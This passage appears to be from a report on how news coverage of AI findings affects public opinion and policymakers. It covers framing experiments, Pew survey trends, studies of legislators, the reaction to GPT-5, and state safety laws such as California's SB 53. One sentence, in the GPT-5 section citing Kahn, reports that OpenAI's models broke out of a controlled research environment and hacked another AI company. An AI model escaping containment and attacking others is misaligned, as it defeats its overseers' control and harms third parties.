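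Some people who had raised the alarm about Mythos publicly reconsidered. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had helped spread the alarm in a video a few days after the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later put himself at "50/50" on the question. But there was no simple error to correct, and by the time Epoch AI published the most careful public assessment, the White House had already been considering new rules for at least a month.

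## What experiments and surveys show about readers

Headlines made AI look weak in the case of Apple's puzzles and dangerous in the case of Mythos. To find out how such stories affect people's beliefs, researchers have to ask readers. Surveys are much more common than experiments, though they rarely show causes. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4%, or about 31 studies, used experiments.

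### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that stories about AI wiping out humanity overshadow present problems such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

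Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

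The extinction headlines modestly raised fears of extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That rise is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it could be due to chance.

The table shows how the extinction headlines affected ratings of immediate risks. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

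| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

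Six of the seven changes were increases, including the only clearly significant one. The single decrease fell just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The results therefore showed no consistent sign that one fear displaced the other.

This counts against the overshadowing argument, though less than the paper's title implies. The title states a general claim, but the evidence is five headlines and a questionnaire in the same sitting, with no later follow-up reported. Rating scales also don't make people choose between risks, so a reader can rate both dangers at nine out of ten and still write to a politician about only one of them. Asking people to rank the risks would be a harder test, and Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, but their main test of distraction used the ratings.

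Hoes and Gilardi's "immediate risks" also don't match reliability risk exactly, because they include harms from programs that work well, such as convincing fake videos, as well as failures such as biased hiring programs. They did not test reports of AI failures separately, so we can't tell from their results whether such reports make people complacent, as Bowman feared.

The University of Zurich's press release was mostly faithful to the paper, but its headline, "Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios," was simpler than the results. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than apocalyptic ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the potential impact of both about equally.

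### How far one article moves opinion

Whole articles may affect readers more than headlines. In an American experiment in May 2024, one group read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another group read a 405-word article about its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Participants then rated AI's likely effects on these areas and on the quality of life, on a seven-point scale from negative to positive. The article about benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the article about risks lowered it by 0.80.

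The articles changed readers' opinions about policy less than their expectations of AI. The unfavourable article increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the favourable one did not reduce it.

These effects are probably larger than the same articles would have in a newspaper, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, and many newspaper readers skim. The control group had no article to read, so its impatient members were not removed, which may have made the groups less comparable. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, a single sentence had very little effect. Support for developing AI was 59% after a hopeful sentence, 55% after a frightening one and 58% after neither.

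Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, came closer to varying how a single finding is reported. They gave 862 people in Germany an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress, and the other stressed uncertainty and possible harm. The article also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, described it as precise and objective, or did neither.

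The progress version increased trust by a reported 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but that figure applies only to articles that described the chatbot in neither way. The other results imply that the effect almost disappeared in the remaining articles.

| Description of the chatbot | Effect of the progress version on trust |
|---|---|
| Neither | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.03 |
| Precise and objective | −0.05 |

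A few words about a chatbot's manner apparently canceled the effect of the article's overall tone. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that such descriptions reassure people who have just read about risks but add little for those who have read about progress.

In their second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about devices that connect brains to computers. The article's tone had no detectable direct effect on trust in the chatbot (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.32). However, the progress version made people slightly less afraid, which was associated with about 0.05 points more trust. The conversation may have replaced the impression left by the article, or an article about labour shortages may have had little bearing on trust in a chatbot explaining these devices.

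### Messages that might make people act

People can fear something without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public to demand safeguards on AI. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages from a set of 18.

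Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, so people were not simply indifferent to capability risk. None of the themes was about AI giving wrong answers, so the test provides no comparison between reliability risk and the others.

Because the method ranks themes, one had to come last even if every message was persuasive. The method also records what people say would move them. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. That is a reason to doubt that the winning messages would produce many petitions. The test did not measure whether any message changed what people believed about AI.

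Trippenbach and colleagues also describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Yet in various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Many people can therefore be concerned about AI while ranking it below other problems, and agenda-setting theory is about how people rank problems.

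### Trusting an answer because it is long

People also form beliefs about AI from the way it answers them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities, which the participants could not see.

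The scores below are AUROCs, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants in this comparison saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models contained useful information about their own errors, but their explanations did not include it. On the multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

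Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the wording expressed certainty. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at spotting errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses that gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence.

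Finally, the researchers selected the responses in which the model's wording matched the probability it assigned to its answer. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this with existing responses and did not test a chatbot that phrases its doubts this way. The matched wording also did not help people answer the questions. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the models, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

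All three models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt better. If the pattern persists, the claim that models "cannot know what they know" might make users less impressed by long, confident answers, which would have helped these participants. But it might also lead users to ignore a model that says it is unsure, even though such statements improved people's judgement. Steyvers and colleagues did not give participants this claim to read, so their results cannot show which effect would be larger.

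### Testing a flattened story against an accurate one

These experiments varied the tone of a text, its topic or the wording of an answer. None gave one group an accurate account of an AI limitation and another group a simplified account of the same limitation, which is the comparison needed to test the argument about simplified coverage. Peters and colleagues ran a similar experiment on generics, but it was not about AI, and they did not ask readers what they feared.

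A direct test could use the Carnegie Mellon study of overconfidence, with four groups:

- The first reads an accurate story that names the models and tasks, gives the dates, and explains that people were overconfident too.
- The second reads a story of the same length headlined "AI can't tell when it's wrong", without those details.
- The third reads the accurate story under the flattened headline, a combination that real newspapers often print.
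- The fourth reads a story about something else.

A parallel set of stories about an AI success would show whether flattening has the opposite effect there.

Researchers would first ask participants what the study had found and whether it applied to the best current models, then ask separately about reliability risk and capability risk. Participants could also divide 100 points of government attention between these and other problems, so that they couldn't give everything the top score. The researchers would repeat the questions after two weeks and after three months.

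The experiment would have to be large because both stories describe the same failure and their effects may differ only slightly. If the true difference between two groups were a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 30% dropped out before the last follow-up, they would have to start with about 2,240 per group, or 9,000 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

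Bowman's argument would gain support if people who read the simplified story worried less about risks from AI capabilities than people who read the accurate one. If they misunderstood the study but worried just as much, the simplified story would have misinformed them, but it would be hard to argue that it made them complacent.

### American concern since 2021

Surveys can at least show whether public concern has changed along with coverage. In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The survey of 3,488 people has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

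The table sets the trend beside the share of Americans who say they have heard or read a lot about AI, from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*

| Year | More concerned than excited | Heard or read a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | no figure |
| 2022 | 38% | 26% |
| 2023 | 52% | 33% |
| 2024 | 51% | 40% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 48% |

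Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, within a year of ChatGPT's release. It has hardly changed since, although the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by another 15 points. This suggests that hearing more about AI does not steadily make people more worried.

The total stayed flat, but between 2023 and 2026 the share who were mainly concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

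A single question about concern cannot distinguish fear of bad advice from fear of cyberattacks. People also have different things in mind when they answer such a question. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*.

Specialists tend to be more favourable, though not on every question. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, cite a comparison in which graduate students in computer science and analytics were more confident and positive about AI than the American public. But Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher estimated that, if AI reaches human-level intelligence, there is a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction. The difference between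 the students and the public does not show that the press misled the public, because people who like a technology are more likely to study it and may also expect to earn a living from it.

### How people think chatbots work

Many people misunderstand what a chatbot does with a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a Searchlight Institute survey that offered Americans four explanations.

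| What a chatbot does when it answers | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer written by a person in the background | 6% |

The second explanation is the right one. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing it and 44% choosing the database.

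The misunderstanding could change how people read news about hallucination. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database may expect it to say when it has no record, and may assume that a false answer comes from a faulty entry that someone can fix. The press has done little to correct this misunderstanding, at least in health coverage, where Zhou and colleagues found that stories on language models rarely explained how the models generate text.

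### Rising trust and less favourable coverage

Public trust in AI can rise even as press coverage becomes more negative. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from the media-monitoring firm CARMA, compares 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 with a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. The share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, while the negative share rose by 15 percentage points. Over the same period, public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30%.

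Respondents chose, from several feelings, the one they had most strongly when they thought about AI's effects on society, and 30% chose trust. Someone who trusted AI a little but feared it more would have chosen fear. The figure could also have risen because some people became less excited, which left trust as their strongest feeling even if they trusted AI no more than before. The increase is therefore weak evidence that people rely on AI more or consider it safer.

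Sanchis offers two explanations that are hard to reconcile. One is that messages about responsible AI are "beginning to resonate", which would mean that communication had raised trust. The other is that everyday experience increasingly shapes people's views, which would help explain why trust rose as coverage became more negative. The survey results cannot show which is right. CARMA writes its advice for public relations professionals, who would probably prefer the first explanation.

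The same data contain a match between press and public that looks much more like agenda-setting.

| Risk | Share of media coverage that encouraged distrust | Share of the public who called it serious |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime and fraud | 18% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 46% |
| Job losses | 20% | 45% |
| Loss of privacy | 15% | 43% |
| AI beyond human oversight | 13% | 40% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% | 36% |
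| Help with making biological or chemical weapons | 1% | 22% |
| Bias | 5% | 20% |

The two rankings are nearly the same, with a correlation of about 0.88 on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw found a similar pattern among voters in Chapel Hill. This result has the same weakness as theirs, since journalists and the public may both be responding to real crimes and layoffs. Coverage may thus be more closely related to which risks people name than to how they feel about AI overall. Even so, more than a fifth of people called AI's help with dangerous weapons a serious risk, although the press hardly mentioned it.

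### What people learn by using AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, though the question changed slightly. Their own use gives these people a source of beliefs about AI that does not depend on journalists.

People who have used AI tools generally view AI more favorably than those who haven't. In their 2024 survey of 1,330 Americans, Palm and colleagues found that users of tools such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower than non-users on a seven-point scale of concern and 0.86 points higher on support for developing AI. Both figures are adjusted for differences in sex, education and trust in science, but people who already liked AI may have been the first to try it.

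Young adults don't fit the pattern. They stand out for their use of AI, yet 48% of those under 30 expect it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Sanchis cites a 2026 Gallup survey in which 22% of young Americans felt excited about AI, down from 36% a year earlier. Some may use chatbots because their classmates and employers do, even though they worry about how AI will affect their careers.

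People can also judge AI's effect on society differently from its effect on their own lives. Among all American adults, 30% say chatbots help their productivity and only 5% say they hurt it, but 40% expect AI's effect on society to be negative and 16% expect it to be positive. Someone who uses a chatbot can learn that it writes good emails but not whether a stronger model could break into a power station, so people still depend on what others tell them about the risks from AI capabilities.

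Experience may also be a poor guide to how reliable a chatbot is, because users often miss its mistakes. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. A user who notices a nonsensical answer may still miss a plausible error about a drug. Users could learn from news reports about errors like these that they had not noticed themselves.

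### Why a link between news and attitudes does not show cause

Researchers often compare people who follow the news closely with people who don't, but questioning the same people twice is a stronger method. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used it with a representative American panel in 2020, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Of the coverage from that period, 55% presented AI as a source of social progress and 33% as something that could run out of control, so the researchers expected people who followed technology news to become more supportive. They found that following technology news predicted changes in support for AI.

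Even when researchers survey the same people repeatedly, something else may explain both what those people read and how their views change. Someone who takes a job at a software company may start reading technology news and also come to like AI more, even if the articles have no influence. Brewer and colleagues also found that, under some conditions, watching science fiction and talking about technology were linked to changes in support, which makes the effect of news hard to isolate.

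Politics complicates the comparison further. *In AI We Trust* (2025) reports that the link between Americans' media diets and their trust in the people who manage AI differs between liberals and conservatives, so an average across all Americans could hide opposite relationships in the two groups. People also choose outlets that suit their politics, so readers of two newspapers would differ even if both printed the same stories about AI.

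Beliefs about AI can change for reasons that have little to do with AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. During that time, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. A researcher who looked only at Democrats could easily have attributed the change to AI headlines.

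## What moves policymakers

Officials can act on a story about AI before public opinion changes, so researchers have studied officials separately from the public. Nobody appears to have tested whether officials respond differently to an accurate account of an AI finding than to a simplified one. The closest experiment compared stories with expert information.

### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Schiff and Schiff, two researchers at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. They randomly chose whether each email told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or just described the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about competition with China. The emails also invited legislators to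 a webinar.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), they reported that stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, compared with the plain description. If 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 134 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information. That difference is too small to show that stories work better, but a single memorable case did at least as well as expert information.

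This helps explain why a striking anecdote about AI might reach a legislator's desk. But clicks don't show whether legislators changed their beliefs or votes, and some may have come from aides. The researchers also did not distort the stories, so they did not test whether an inaccurate one would have drawn as many clicks. Legislators responded equally to emails about ethics and emails about economic competition, regardless of party, but none of the results concern warnings about capability risk.

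Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the think tank's email, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. For legislators in those states, the email may have been one of the first accounts of AI policy they received, with few earlier ones to compete with.

### Tweets, newspapers and Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether Congress pays more attention to AI when the public or the press does. Using data from 2017 to 2019, he compared the weekly totals of public tweets with the hashtag "#AI" (4.9 million in all), tweets about AI by members of Congress (1,477), and *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence (5,773).

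The table shows how much more Congress tweeted about each subject in weeks when public tweets or newspaper articles about it were one standard deviation higher.

| Subject | More public tweets | More *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22% (P = 0.003) | +13% (P = 0.02) |
| Innovation and the economy | +20% (P = 0.02) | +18% (P = 0.01) |
| Ethics and social effects | +13% (P = 0.15) | +14% (P = 0.08) |
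| International competition | +4% (P = 0.73) | +4% (P = 0.74) |

All of Congress posted fewer than seven tweets about AI in an average week, so a 22% increase is only about one and a half more per week.

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI's economic side, but the table doesn't fully support this. The estimate for newspaper articles about ethics (14%) is as large as the one for articles about AI in general (13%). It is less certain because Congress tweeted about ethics only twice a week, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

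These comparisons are within the same week, so it is also unclear which group was leading. Schiff points out that Congress's tweets predicted only a 2% rise in the public's, and thinks this makes it less likely that outside events drove both. But a weekly total of seven tweets varies much more in percentage terms than one of 31,000, and the association was about equally significant in both directions. His second analysis is better evidence. It tested whether one group's messages predicted another's in the following weeks, and it included all three groups at once. Public tweets still predicted Congress's, but not the reverse. The *New York Times*'s influence was borderline.

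Newspaper articles about AI did not predict how much the public tweeted about it (−0.1%), which counts against the idea that news coverage reaches Congress through public opinion. But people who use the hashtag "#AI" are unusual, and many probably follow the technology without prompting from newspapers. Coverage may have reached Congress directly, or newspapers and Congress may have responded to the same events.

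The study measures attention, the subject of agenda-setting theory, rather than opinions. It also ends before AI safety became a common subject in Washington. Schiff notes that a "safety" frame has grown since then, but he did not measure it separately.

### When officials follow evidence

Two studies suggest that officials respond to careful evidence and don't simply absorb headlines. One of them, *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021), gave local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. The policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence, whether the findings suited Republicans or Democrats.

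In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) measured how briefings affected whether legislators cosponsored bills. A staff member of the Veterans Caucus in a Southern state legislature briefed legislators individually on randomly chosen veterans bills. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer said he met with about 75 legislators. Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it. Only about 10% of legislators cosponsored a typical veterans bill, so the increase was about five percentage points.

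One of Zelizer's briefings criticized a bill for a drafting flaw. Legislators who received that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill and less likely to vote for it. The briefings also widened divisions, since they persuaded legislators already inclined to support a bill but not those inclined against it.

The source of the information matters too. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) had a staff member and a citizen lobbyist give the same information to different legislators.

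| Who gave the briefing | Legislators who cosponsored the bill |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% |
| Citizen lobbyist | 13.5% |
| Legislative staff member | 26.7% |

The staff member's advantage is smaller than it looks because he happened to be assigned bills that were already more popular. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate the effect of his briefings at four points. The lobbyist had no detectable effect. Neither did professional lobbyists in three further experiments in a Northern state, who sent legislators about a page of information and asked them to tweet their support.

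AI companies and safety groups both lobby legislators, so there is reason to doubt that a striking finding will change a vote merely because a lobbyist forwards it. The same finding might have more influence in a staff briefing, whether or not it is accurate. But evidence from veterans bills may not apply to AI. Lee used established findings, while experts disagree about where AI is heading and a test result can be out of date within months.

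### Where officials learn about AI

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later. Republican officials moved towards majority support for regulation, which Democrats already supported more strongly. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. News coverage may have changed the Republicans' minds, but using ChatGPT or hearing from voters may have done so too.

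More recent surveys ask Washington insiders where they get their information, though usually about policy in general. Avoq's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) says that Democrats mostly read news sites, Republicans read newsletters, and insiders who identify with Donald Trump's movement favour X and search engines. According to Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026), half the respondents to another survey thought podcasts were at least as influential as traditional media. Consultancies and polling firms with services to sell ran these surveys. If the results are roughly right, a study of newspapers alone will miss much of what policymakers read and hear.

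Chatbots have become another source of information for policymakers. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. The share who said AI informs their perspective on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, about the same as the shares for experts and web searches. It was 30% among Republicans and 23% among Democrats. In the survey that Beecher Local describes, only 4% of respondents had high confidence in the accuracy of news and policy information from AI.

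The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) gives examples of chatbot use in Congress from Washington Post interviews. One congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about health programmes on long drives. He compares it to talking to an expert, but says "you don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct". Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed a summary of an amendment that still contained part of the chatbot's interface, including the words "Claude responded".

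Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll described in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) use AI in their work. Using AI doesn't seem to settle what legislators think about regulating it. A chatbot that broadens a finding, as many did in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, could put an overly broad claim into a briefing without a journalist's involvement. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

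### GPT-5 and the "Doomer narratives"

The clearest case of officials repeating a simplified story about AI came in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, after more than two years of anticipation, and the launch went badly. The software that chose which version of the model answered each question was faulty, users disliked the model's new personality, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things". Within days, many commentators had gone from calling GPT-5 a disappointment to saying that AI progress was slowing.

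CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave a more measured account that month. GPT-5 took first place on two popular rankings, but usually by only a few percentage points, and it was only modestly better than OpenAI's other recent models. CSET expected GPT-5 to affect mainly ordinary users. According to Altman, only a small percentage of paying users used reasoning models on any given day before GPT-5, which gave everybody access to one.

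On August 9, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to predictions that one company's model would start improving itself, rapidly reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and leave every competitor behind. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, quote his reasons at length:

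- The leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", and five American companies were competing to build the best one.
- Free, open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.
- Many specialized products were likely to share the market, instead of one superintelligence taking all of it.
- Models still needed people to set their goals, give them context and check their work.

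He also called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", but acknowledged that the situation could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks's reasons address the particular prediction he had in mind better than they address general worries about capability risk. Close competition shows that no company has pulled far ahead, but it doesn't show how fast they are all moving. Cheap open models make a monopoly less likely, but they also make it easier for criminals to get a capable model. People may also be unable to control a model that needs their direction. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked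 another AI company.

Krishnan's claim is harder to defend. One company's product can't prove that AGI is far away, particularly when the company chose the product's name. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that GPT-5 was not a much bigger model than its predecessors and that OpenAI would previously have called such an update something like "4.5". OpenAI had released several strong models since GPT-4, so GPT-5 looked like a small improvement. If OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to o3, an earlier reasoning model, the public might have seen a large one.

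Transformer's main evidence was a METR graph estimating the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length had been growing exponentially, and GPT-5 fit the trend. The same issue reported METR's warning that automatic scoring may overstate how useful AI agents are in practice, because code that passes the tests can still be too poor to use. The graph was good evidence that progress had not slowed, but weaker evidence of how much the models could do in a real job.

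Transformer warned that the episode could leave "people like Sacks having a false sense of security" and make preparing for much more powerful AI seem less urgent. This concern applies Bowman's argument about underclaiming to a government.

### Did the story change the advisers' minds?

Sacks posted two days after the launch, which suggests a connection, but he does not mention GPT-5 in the passages that Axios and Lichtenberg quote, and he already favoured light regulation. On July 23, two weeks before the launch, the White House had published an AI Action Plan, which Sacks wrote with two others. According to CSET, the plan contained a promise to repeal restrictive rules and a proposal to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. It also included research into how to understand and control AI systems, so Sacks and his co-authors had not dismissed safety.

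Sacks's later statements are more revealing. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reports that in January 2026 Sacks argued against state AI laws on the grounds that they could help China win. In August 2026, after leaving the White House, he opposed a federal AI regulator for the same reason. Kahn reports that Sacks also said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the most advanced AI was too powerful to share widely, while Sacks's own side thought it "too powerful to centralize".

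In one year Sacks went from calling AGI overhyped to calling the most advanced AI too powerful for a few companies to control, and he opposed strict regulation throughout. If his view of AI's abilities had been the main reason for his policy, the policy should have changed too. More probably, he used the disappointment with GPT-5 to support a position he already held. The simplified story could still have done harm, because it gave him an argument that other people may have found convincing.

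### The laws that followed

California's SB 53 is the best test of whether GPT-5's reception made policymakers complacent, because legislators were still working on the bill at the time and complacency should have stalled it. The bill requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, five weeks after GPT-5's launch, and the senate gave final approval by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) records that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29.

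The senate had earlier approved SB 53 by 37 to 0, but that was a much smaller bill, about protecting whistleblowers and building a public computing cluster. State senator Scott Wiener added the rules on catastrophic risk in July, so comparing that vote with the later one doesn't show that support fell after GPT-5.

A better argument for complacency is that the bill got weaker over the summer. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection together show what changed. The committee published the first, *SB 53* (2025), in July and the second for a hearing on September 11.

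| | Earlier version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Yearly revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for a state office |
| People killed or seriously injured in a "catastrophe" | More than 100 | More than 50 |

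All but the last of these changes made the bill easier on companies. The committee said legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", and industry groups had been opposing it since before GPT-5 came out. Legislators often make concessions in the last weeks of a session. Neither analysis cites a feeling that AI was slowing down as a reason for these concessions, though it might have made legislators more willing to make them.

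New York's RAISE Act is a weaker test because the legislature passed it eight weeks before GPT-5 launched. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) gives the date of passage as June 12, 2025. Only the governor's decision to sign it, in December, came after the launch. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the act goes beyond California's law in some respects, such as creating an enforcement office funded by developers. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, so the Illinois law can't show how long any effect of GPT-5 lasted.

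In *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) count about 100 new AI laws in 38 states in 2025, mostly on practical matters such as protecting children and consumers. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, describe the next round of sessions as the busiest yet.

The federal government moved the other way. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which set up a Justice Department team to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace them. But Congress had already failed twice to override the states, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026). One attempt, a ten-year ban on state regulation, collapsed before GPT-5's release. Among congressional aides surveyed,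 57% wanted a mixture of federal and state rules (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026).

The White House was pursuing this policy before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and continued it afterwards, so there was no change in policy for GPT-5 to explain. The administration also stopped treating powerful AI as a distant prospect. After the Mythos announcement it considered new rules on releasing models, and in June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Kahn. If the disappointment of 2025 did give the White House a false sense of security, it lasted less than a year.

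The states closest to regulating advanced AI went ahead, even though the "false sense of security" argument implied a loss of urgency. California might have kept the audits if GPT-5 had impressed everyone, but nobody can know.

### Findings quoted in support of a bill

Legislators and campaigners often cite research on AI. To tell whether a finding influenced a law or was only used to argue for it, it helps to check whether the finding came before the decision and whether it changed the law's text.

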